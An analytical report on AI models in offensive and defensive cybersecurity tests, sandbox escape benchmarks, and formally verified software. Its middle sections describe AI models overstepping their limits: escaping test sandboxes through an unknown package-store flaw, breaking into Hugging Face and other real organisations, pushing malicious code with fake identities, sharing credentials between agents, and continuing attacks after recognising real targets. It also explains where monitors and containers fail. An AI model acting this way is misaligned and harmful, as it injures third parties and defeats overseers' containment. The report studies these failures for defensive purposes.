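Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added AI defenders to several simulated networks. The defenders could fix weak settings, look for intruders and respond to them during the attack. Without a defender, the AI attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100%, depending on the network. On the networks with a defender, it was between 0% and 55%.

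| Network | Without a defender | With the stronger AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags captured | No flags captured |
| 30 machines | All flags captured | No flags captured |
| Military, 16 machines | All 16 machines taken | No machines taken |
| Enterprise, 13 machines | 11 machines taken | 45% fewer, or about 6 |

A later paper by some of the same researchers describes this as a reduction *by* 0–55%, which would be a much weaker result. The original figures measure the success that remained after the researchers added a defender. The 55% seems to come from the enterprise network, where the attacker also took three times as long to make progress.

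The zeros for the first two networks come from the most effective defensive strategy. The researchers tried placing one defender at a choke point, one on every machine, or a single one with full control of all the machines. Sessions on these networks lasted an hour, and the stronger defender, Claude Opus 4.6, finished its first round of repairs within 4 to 15 minutes. The defence may therefore have succeeded mainly by removing weaknesses quickly, with detection and response playing a small part.

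The scoring also made defense easier than it would be in practice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags or compromised machines, so a defender lost no points for shutting down a service that a real company would need.

More surprisingly, a smaller model, alias2-mini, protected as many flags as Opus 4.6 did when defending the simpler networks. As an attacker, it captured none of the flags on those networks and only 1 of 27 on a harder one. Defence may therefore require much less capability than attack, at least when the defender has full access to a simple network. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, so an independent replication would be valuable.

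On the enterprise network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6, but it then failed to replace the log-in details and locked itself out of the system. Because it could not act on the early warning, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more contests, ten on an enterprise network and ten on a military one. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, imitating five state-linked hacking groups in turn. The defender, either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacker broke into the enterprise network every time, taking between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, every contest ended in a win for the defender or a stalemate.

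The outcome therefore depended on the network, not on which group the attacker imitated or which model defended. But the attackers had only about five and a half hours. In earlier runs without a defender, an AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take the whole enterprise network and about 48 hours to take the whole military one. The attackers might have made little progress on the military network in five and a half hours even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Matching runs of the same length without a defender would show how much the defender and the network's design each contributed to the result.

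In 8 of the 10 enterprise contests, the attacker took over the program the defender was using to manage the machines, and then controlled the machines through it. Such a program lets a defender respond on every machine at once, but an attacker who compromises it puts them all at risk.

Some of these contests used the same model on both sides, so they come closer than AISI's ranges to testing the parity claim, which is that improvements in AI will help attacker and defender equally. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect this but did not test it by upgrading both sides together, and the enterprise results show that identical models do not guarantee a draw.

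An earlier contest, from 2025, also had AI agents attacking and defending at the same time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two roles, but the contest's 23 matches are too few to rule out a substantial advantage for either. If each match had a single winner and defenders truly won 65% of the time, a contest of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four.

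### Commercial protection that remembers

Most companies rely on commercial endpoint protection, which increasingly blocks accounts and isolates machines automatically. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) installed one of the leading products, Microsoft Defender XDR, on an eight-machine network. They attacked the network with NodeZero, an automated attack-testing program made by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

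In the early trials, the product stopped NodeZero almost completely for several runs in a row. Alerts from previous runs had accumulated, so the product rated the machines as high-risk. It restricted accounts, isolated machines and cut off NodeZero's attempts to steal log-in details before they produced useful data. Prinos and Brush wanted every run to start under the same conditions, so they began clearing the old alerts before each one.

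Resetting the range between runs was sensible for the experiment, but a real company would not wipe its security records after every failed attack. The calculation that turns a 30% chance of success into 97% over ten attempts assumes that each attempt starts afresh, as it does when the range is reset. If defenders can learn from failed attacks, an attacker's early failures can make later attempts less likely to succeed.

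Prinos and Brush did not set out to measure how often the product stops attacks, and an attacker that took more trouble to avoid alerts might have done better. They also cite less encouraging research on such products. An earlier assessment of eleven of them found that most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. Another study, covering four years, found that security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Detecting an attacker doesn't help if the security team misses those alerts.

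### Lower scores on more varied targets

AI attackers have done much worse on a broader collection of targets. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems. The systems looked for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, given only each application's address. They also tried to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, some of which had decoys, antivirus software or other defences.

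| Task | Best system's score | With detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, scored highest in both cases. It is older than the Astra models, so the gap between these scores and Zero Energy's 100% partly reflects progress in AI. Zero Energy also required only one successful route to one goal, whereas the web tasks gave credit for each vulnerability a system found and exploited. A real attacker may need only one vulnerability, and a score of 16.1% corresponds to about 18, or more than one per application on average.

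The scores are more useful for showing where the systems had trouble. Hints about the location and type of each vulnerability doubled the web score, so working out where to attack was much of the difficulty. Systems often missed hidden parts of an application, gave inconsistent results when they repeated a task and failed to complete long sequences of steps. These weaknesses would have mattered less in Zero Energy, where the router mistake meant the models did not have to break in from outside.

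Liu and colleagues also found that the systems triggered decoys and left warning signs for defenders. In some cases the systems adapted their attacks to get past defences on individual machines, and they discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular software. They could therefore defeat some controls but were still easy to notice.

### Speed, stealth and staying in

Ranges are good at measuring how far an attacker gets through a passive network. The goal is clear, a program can check whether the attacker has reached it, and researchers can repeat the test with another model or a larger budget. Ranges are much worse at measuring whether the attacker could have stayed hidden. The Last Ones did not penalize a model for setting off alerts, so the model had no reason to avoid detection.

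Some evidence suggests that stealth does not automatically improve with other abilities. On Irregular's short challenges in avoiding detection, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, although GPT-6 Astra was far better at attacking real products and at getting through Zero Energy. A more capable model can therefore be much better at breaking in but no better at hiding, which would favour defenders who monitor their networks. However, Irregular's result covers only one pair of models, and a developer or attacker could train a model specifically for stealth.

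A fast attacker also has less need to hide. Lohn's model of delay and detection gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. If a defender takes 24 hours on average to notice an intruder, and is equally likely to do so in any hour, an attack lasting t hours goes unnoticed with probability e^(−t/24). That probability is 17% for GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours and 53% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours. The two models did equally well on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be three times as likely to finish unnoticed against this defender. If the defender noticed intruders in 8 hours on average, the chances would fall to about 0.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

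These figures assume that both models take the same number of suspicious actions per hour, which nobody has measured. If the faster model instead takes the same total number in less time, and the defender's software reacts to each action, most of its advantage disappears. The advantage is greatest against human analysts, who need time to read an alert and decide what to do.

The AISI results also don't show whether a model could keep its access. A run on Zero Energy counted as a success once the model had recovered the secret that gave it administrative control. A spy who wants to read a company's research for months has to keep access despite password changes, software updates and searches by suspicious staff. An attacker who only wants to copy one file or disable the machines may not need lasting access.

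AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. Zero Energy added automated protection but no responders. To measure what responders contribute, researchers would need to run the same attack on the same hardened network with and without them, keep the record of alerts from one attempt to the next, and include ordinary users whose work the defender must not interrupt.

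## Sandbox escapes in tests and in real incidents

Evaluators normally use a sandbox to confine an AI model while it attacks a practice target, so the sandbox is itself a security control. In 2026 several AI developers and testers disclosed that models had reached real organisations from inside their test environments, in one case by breaking out and in the others because nothing was stopping them.

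### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes for AI agents are containers, virtual machines or a combination of the two. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, called the host. When a program in the container opens a file or sends data, the host's kernel carries out the request and should refuse anything beyond the container's limits. A flaw in that kernel can therefore give a program in the container access to the whole host.

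A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor sits between that kernel and the host's hardware. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break the hypervisor to get out. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, explains that a kernel usually has more for attackers to target than a hypervisor does. For this reason, engineers generally consider containers the weaker form of isolation, but containers slow programs down less.

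According to Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the National Cyber Security Centre advises that containers are generally not a strong security boundary on their own. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need. Putting one container inside another would add much less protection, because the same kernel flaw could defeat both. Large AI providers typically use something stronger than an ordinary container, but many open-source agents and developers' own tools do not.

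### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, who work at AISI and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well AI models escape from containers. In each of its 18 tasks, the researchers deliberately added a documented weakness. Some weaknesses are mistakes in a container's settings, and others are known flaws in the kernel or in the software that runs containers. The model can run commands inside the container and is told to escape, but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it retrieves a flag stored outside the container. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still confined.

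In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, an expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two other experts gave similar ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour, and the hardest should take one to two hours.

Each model made five attempts at every task, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The best models of late 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did well on levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of attempts on level 3 and never succeeded on levels 4 and 5. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of all attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using all its tokens, so the difference may partly reflect less persistence or more refusals rather than less skill.

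By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. That is a generous standard, since a model with a 40% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time. The number of failed attempts is more informative. The table assumes each model made all 90 attempts.

| Model | Failed attempts | Sandbox crashed | Other failures | Success rate |
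|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 0 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 11 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 11 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 64% |

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model crashed its own sandbox while trying to exploit it and could not continue. These failures are poor evidence that the weakness was too hard to exploit, but Marchand and colleagues had good reason to count them as failures, because a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the attack. These crashes happened in 16% of the model's attempts, so a defender who investigated every crash would have a fair chance of noticing an attacker that kept trying.

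The improvement since late 2025 is partly due to the newer models' larger budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times what the earlier models had. It is fairer to compare Mythos Preview with the other three models in the table, because all four had the larger budget. That comparison supports the claim that success is rising, at least for containers with a known vulnerability.

### A known hole or a sound boundary

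SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can escape a container with a deliberately added weakness. Every successful breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability, and the benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor. Because these containers are not well-engineered controls, even a perfect score would not show that capability defeats such controls.

The chance that a model escapes from a real container depends on two things:

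P(escape) = P(usable hole) × P(model finds and uses it, given that it exists)

The benchmark measures only how often a model exploits a weakness that is already there. If one container in 20 has a weakness like those in the test, raising the model's success rate from 49%, the overall figure for Opus 4.5, to 84% increases the chance of escape from about 2.5% to 4.2%. Even a model that always succeeded would escape only 5% of the time. Configuring containers carefully and patching them promptly lowers that limit for any model.

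There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the ceiling. One is that builders may underestimate how many holes they have left. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended ways out, two of which used default login details on the surrounding virtual machine. AISI says such gaps occur even when the designers are security-conscious. The other reason is that more capable models can also find holes nobody knew about, which raises the first probability as well as the second.

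### OpenAI's escape through an unknown flaw

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment while taking the ExploitGym test with safeguards off. The environment had no direct internet connection, and the only outside system the models were allowed to reach was an internal store of software packages they could install. The models found and exploited a zero-day vulnerability in that store, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

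The models combined zero-days in Hugging Face's systems with log-in credentials that users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it.

### Tests with an open internet connection

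The other developers' cases came from tests built by Irregular, the security firm that also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the test machines were connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off. Claude models used weaknesses such as poor passwords to break into three real organisations, and in the most serious case reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems before the public registry automatically removed it.

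Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes how a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during a capture-the-flag test. The models attacked a real domain, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and at one point used credentials they had found for that domain.

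Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that internet access was again available by mistake and that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two, then stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said the incidents caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies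 in security test* (2026).

These cases are not independent, so counting each developer's disclosure as a separate defeat of a security control would exaggerate the evidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its different customers' disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario, though Anthropic's incidents involved several scenarios. In the shared scenario, Irregular had chosen a company name that unintentionally matched a real domain. Irregular adds that the domain lacked several common security practices, so most leading models could easily exploit it.

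The error was also easy to miss. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says they usually occur after hundreds of steps. Because models so rarely misuse an open connection, months without an incident would have been weak evidence that the tests were sealed off from the internet.

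### AISI's deliberately open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools and the test would be realistic. AISI relied on virtual machines to protect its own systems, and wrongly assumed that the models would not use the connection against outsiders. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

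In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour of the alert. But the team was using general monitoring, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself.

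Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Neither model had to break a barrier to reach the internet, so the difference reflects how they pursued the task rather than their ability to escape. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made it appear to the model that no permitted solution existed.

### When only the model's restraint is left

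Where the connection was open, the outcome depended largely on whether the model stopped. Gemini and one of Anthropic's research models stopped after identifying their targets as real. Claude Opus 4.7 also identified its target as a real company, but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the research model's attack, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped in the original incident only by luck.

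In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Better training can evidently make incidents less common, but with a failure rate of about 30%, it cannot replace a closed connection.

OpenAI believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. As with Zero Energy, though, such safeguards have little bearing on whether the barrier itself would hold.

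### Defeated controls and missing ones

One incident can involve several controls that fared differently, so it is clearer to sort the controls than the incidents.

| Control | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store, the only permitted exit | Models exploited an unknown flaw | Defeated |
| OpenAI's outbound network controls | They blocked one agent, which then got around them through the package store | Defeated by another route |
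| Isolation of Irregular's tests from the internet | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Absent |
| Log-ins at several outside organisations | Models guessed passwords or used exposed credentials | Poorly protected |
| Limits on AISI's internet connection | AISI left access open on purpose | Absent by design |
| AISI's virtual machines | No agent tried to break out | Not tested |
| The open-source project's human review | A maintainer refused the malicious code | Held |

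Only OpenAI's case could plausibly count as the defeat of a well-engineered control. The facts are fairly well supported. JFrog, which develops the package store, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. OpenAI had designed the environment with specific threats in mind, including unauthorised outbound traffic.

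But there were earlier signs that the package store was not a reliable barrier. In May, agents in training runs used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrative control of the store through a previously unknown flaw. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

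The store became unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered the intrusion the following day. It blocked the vulnerable parts, withdrew a log-in that many workloads shared, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI had fixed the known flaw but still relied on a component that agents had already got past, and they found another flaw in it.

This fits Anderson's argument about large products with many bugs. The package store was complex outside software, not a small component built mainly to keep attackers in. By July, OpenAI also had direct evidence that the store could fail. The June break is therefore better evidence than the July escape that a capable model can defeat a control whose builders had thought about the threat. Neither is strong evidence about a control that outsiders had thoroughly reviewed, because OpenAI's account does not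 describe such a review.

The design also hadn't allowed for agents sharing their progress. They left one another messages in the package store, including credentials and working tools, so later agents could build on what earlier ones had done. Attackers in Lohn's model similarly do not have to start again after each failure. OpenAI concluded that organisations need several overlapping, independent controls.

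The incident is less useful for comparing attackers of different capability. A research model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work, which fits the claim that success rises with capability. But OpenAI had trained that model while agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the package store, so its success may partly reflect practice at exploiting this environment.

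On 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to take control of an underlying machine. SandboxEscapeBench deliberately plants this kind of flaw. This later attack cannot explain the original escape, but it shows that parts of the environment were vulnerable to known attacks as well as new ones.

OpenAI then required its research workloads to run in small virtual machines, initially with no outbound network access, and removed the package store from the environment. This setup is closer to what the National Cyber Security Centre recommends. The change also shows that stricter containment was available before the escape, though it would have slowed research somewhat. These cases are little evidence of how well a hypervisor would withstand an attack, because SandboxEscapeBench excluded attacks on hypervisors and AISI's agents never attempted one.

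The evidence for the second group is stronger in one respect, because the developers and Irregular broadly agree about what went wrong. None of the models had to defeat a control to get online. Martin notes that in most of the summer's cases, the models then got into real systems by basic means. These tests can be called poorly contained regardless of how they ended, because Anthropic acknowledges that nobody had properly checked every route to the internet before they began.

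These incidents therefore provide almost no evidence on whether capability defeats well-engineered controls. They are good evidence that expert organisations can leave out a control or wrongly believe that one is working. They also show how greater capability makes such mistakes more harmful, since a model that could not attack a real company would have done little damage with the same open connection.

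Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like these, but warns that this may not remain true as models become stronger. The expectation is well supported, because closing the connection would have stopped the models in Irregular's own tests from reaching real companies. The evidence for the warning comes mainly from OpenAI's package store, where the models found a way to open a connection that was supposed to be closed.

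## Formally verified software under attack

An ordinary sandbox may have holes that nobody has discovered, and OpenAI's models found one that its engineers had missed. Formal verification can rule out such holes, but only in the part of a system that a proof covers and only if the proof's assumptions are true.

### What a proof delivers

A tiny program that handles withdrawals from a bank account is enough to show how verification works.

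1. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must achieve. Here it is that if the balance starts at zero or more, it will still be zero or more after any withdrawal.
2. The program compares the requested amount with the balance. If the amount is no larger, the program subtracts it. Otherwise it does nothing.
3. The proof has two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, then the balance minus the amount is at least zero. If the amount is larger, the balance doesn't change, so it is still at least zero.
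4. The checker is a separate piece of software that compares every step of the proof with fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

The proof covers every possible balance and amount, which testing could never do. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, so users need to trust the checker, not the person or AI that found the proof.

The bank can still lose money. Suppose a customer withdraws −100. That is less than the balance, so the program subtracts −100 and the account gains 100. The program has met its specification because the balance stays above zero, but the specification was too weak to rule out this withdrawal.

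The proof also used ordinary whole numbers, but many programs store a number in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If an account holds 2 billion and someone withdraws −1 billion, the result wraps round to about −1.29 billion. If an account holds 100 and two withdrawals of 80 arrive at the same moment, both may pass the comparison before either subtraction happens, leaving −60. In both cases the logic is sound, but the proof assumed a machine that can store numbers of any size and a program that handles one request at a time.

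In Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the researchers who verified seL4 give the same warning about their own work: a formal proof shows exactly what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has to run with full control of the machine. It shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its proofs form a chain. One set establishes that anything behaving as the specification describes will stop a program from changing or reading another's data without permission. Another establishes that the kernel's C code does behave that way. On some processors, a further proof establishes that the machine code matches the C code, so a faulty compiler can't undo the result.

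If the assumptions hold, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, as seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains. These include the memory errors behind many of the exploits in ExploitGym.

Proving the kernel correct took far more work than writing it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and its proof about 480,000, or 48 for every line of code. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving the tools.

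seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what still has to be trusted.

| Outside the proof | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly (low-level processor instructions) | The instructions are correct |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code | The kernel starts in a sound state |
| The processor and memory | They work as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with them |
| Caches and related memory hardware | The kernel manages them correctly |
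| Devices that can write directly to memory | They are absent or well behaved, so their drivers need proofs of their own |
| Leaks through timing | The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak |

The last assumption matters only for secrecy, and the seL4 team says it is false. The proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data but not through how long operations take. The treatment of virtual memory also leaves some room for human error, because the checker could not ensure that the team listed every condition the argument depends on.

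Proof coverage also depends on the version. The mixed-criticality version, which lets critical and less critical tasks share a machine, had no proof of correctness on any processor until June 2026. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, finished one for RISC-V that month. In August, Proofcraft completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

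The developers of seL4 report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. These results are self-reported, but the comparison is good because the same project produced and tested both kinds of code.

The kernel's small size explains part of this record. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an AI run that found 948 flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user more control of the machine. That is about one flaw per 42,000 lines in a kernel of roughly 40 million lines, so 10,000 lines of equally good code would probably contain none. But functional correctness defects are a much broader category, because they include any departure from the specification. If unverified code of similar quality had one such defect per thousand lines, 10,000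 lines would contain ten on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 22,000. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of defects.

The unverified parts have had more serious problems. The release notes for version 14.0.0 of seL4 (2025) describe a defect that let a program crash the kernel when seL4 used Intel's support for virtual machines. The defect had existed since version 4.0.0, but only in configurations without a proof. Version 16.0.0 (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache handling on older Arm processors. People found some of the other problems fixed in that release while extending the proofs.

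### Attacking the HACMS drones

The record of defects mostly reflects ordinary use and testing. The best public evidence on deliberate attacks against verified software comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A professional red team attacked the vehicles before and after the rebuild.

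The threat model gave the attackers complete knowledge of the system, including its source code, but no physical access. In the first assessment, they had six weeks and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. They compromised the helicopter within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*).

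After the first 18-month phase, the red team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter and could not break in. The second phase included a harder test, in which the vehicles' mission computers ran seL4 and were each divided into two partitions. One held the critical software and the other ran ordinary Linux with a camera application. The red team received administrator access to the Linux partition, but after six weeks it had not broken out of the partition or disrupted flight. It also launched an attack from that partition during a quadcopter flight, which destroyed the camera application but left the flight controls working.

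This second test is better evidence about seL4 than the first, because the kernel was responsible for isolating the partitions and the attackers had already defeated every defense on their side of it. Security improved between the baseline and the first phase for several reasons. The original quadcopter had almost no security. The researchers gave it new hardware, made it reject unauthenticated messages and rewrote much of its software in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. They also had the red team's list of flaws to work from. Even without proofs, these changes would have made the quadcopter much harder to attack.

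The red team came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company Assured Information Security, which did most of the hands-on attacking. Oxford worked on analysis tools. Fisher and colleagues give no headcount, so it is hard to say how much effort went into the six weeks.

The failed attacks are also weak statistical evidence. Fisher and colleagues describe three on the air vehicles, two against the quadcopter and one against the helicopter. A team with a 63% chance of success each time would still fail all three times in one case out of 20, if the results were independent. The proof makes the failures more convincing because it gives a reason to expect them. A larger team with a year to work might have found a way around the proof, and no one has tried the same test with the AI models of 2026.

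Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, describes the vehicles' resistance to many important classes of attack as unprecedented. But it also reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme, in three areas:

- Some specifications did not match what people wanted. An aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in, and a ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.
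- The programme had excluded many aspects of communications security from its scope, and the vehicles were still vulnerable there.
- Engineers who were not experts in the verification tools sometimes believed they were getting stronger guarantees than the tools provided.

Cofer and colleagues, who helped build the aircraft, write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts. This is hard to reconcile with an aircraft leaving its permitted area, which the researchers had added verified software to prevent. Perhaps the builders did not count a mistake in the specification as a vulnerability, although the aircraft's owner would care about it just as much. The two accounts agree more closely on the narrower claim that the attackers found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components.

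In August 2021, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to try to take over the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that nobody succeeded. The open invitation brought in more kinds of attackers, but people at a conference have only a few days and little reason to reveal a valuable zero-day in a demonstration.

### Counting flaws on both sides of the proof

Other researchers have searched verified software for bugs and recorded which parts contained them. This is often more informative than a failed attack because it lets us compare proved and unproved code.

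In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random programs, then looked for cases where the same program gave different answers when built with different compilers. They found 325 bugs across various compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. The bugs they found in CompCert were in an unverified early stage and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time turned up no wrong-code errors in its verified middle stages, although the researchers had found such errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

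The comparison is strong because Csmith tested all the compilers in the same way. CompCert was also a practical compiler. The code it produced ran about 12% slower than code from a popular compiler at a common setting, and its developer needed three person-years to write and prove it. However, testing with random programs is different from an attack by someone who studies the proof to find what it omits.

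Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied the omissions in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three systems whose developers had proved that groups of computers would stay consistent, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. Most occurred where verified code met unverified code, for example where a program sent data over the network or saved it to disk. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, even though such protocols are easy to get wrong.

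These 16 bugs support both sides of the argument about capability. The proofs established what they were claimed to establish, but a user's server could still crash. The bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code that each system relied on, and Fonseca and colleagues used this to build a testing tool that could detect 13 of them automatically. An attacker can use the same knowledge to decide where to look.

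### When an assumption fails everywhere at once

The flaws in those three systems affected only a few users, but a false assumption about widely used hardware or standards can affect almost everyone.

Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, is a family of weaknesses in processors from most major manufacturers. The affected processors computed the right answers but left traces from which an attacker could work out secrets. A proof that models only a processor's answers doesn't cover such leaks. seL4 version 9.0.0 added protection against Spectre and the related Meltdown weakness on Intel-type processors. seL4's secrecy proof had always excluded timing, so Spectre didn't contradict it, but many users would have expected a kernel with such a proof to keep secrets on their hardware.

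Wi-Fi had a similar failure in October 2017, when Vanhoef and Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks. More than a decade earlier, other researchers had proved that WPA2's procedure for two devices to agree on a key was secure. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack violated none of the properties in that proof. The proof modelled how the devices agreed on the key but not when they should start using it, which is where real devices failed.

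Both failures had existed for years before anyone published them, although many experts had studied the technology. That should worry anyone relying on a long list of assumptions that nobody has yet broken. A written list is still better than none, because it lets users take precautions. seL4's users knew before Spectre appeared that the proof did not cover timing, and could have avoided running untrusted software on the same processor as their secrets.

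### How much is left to attack

No attacker, however capable, can make a correct proof false. Greater capability helps an attacker only with what the proof does not guarantee: that the specification is right, the assumptions hold, the unverified code is sound and the tools work correctly. Whether greater capability defeats a verified system therefore depends on how much the proof leaves out and how many exploitable flaws there are in what it leaves out.

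A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose the unproved remainder contains m usable flaws on average, scattered at random. Even an attacker who finds every flaw there can succeed only if there is at least one, which has probability

1 − e^(−m)

If there is one usable flaw per 10,000 lines, the 1,540 lines of assembly and start-up code around seL4 give m = 0.154, and the attacker's chance cannot exceed 14%. Now suppose that a product adds 100,000 lines of unverified drivers and applications, and that a flaw in any of them would be enough. Then m is about 10 and a perfect attacker would almost certainly succeed. The kernel's proof would still be correct, but it would have made little difference to that attacker. (The flaw rate is only an illustration, and the model leaves out hardware and mistakes in the specification.)

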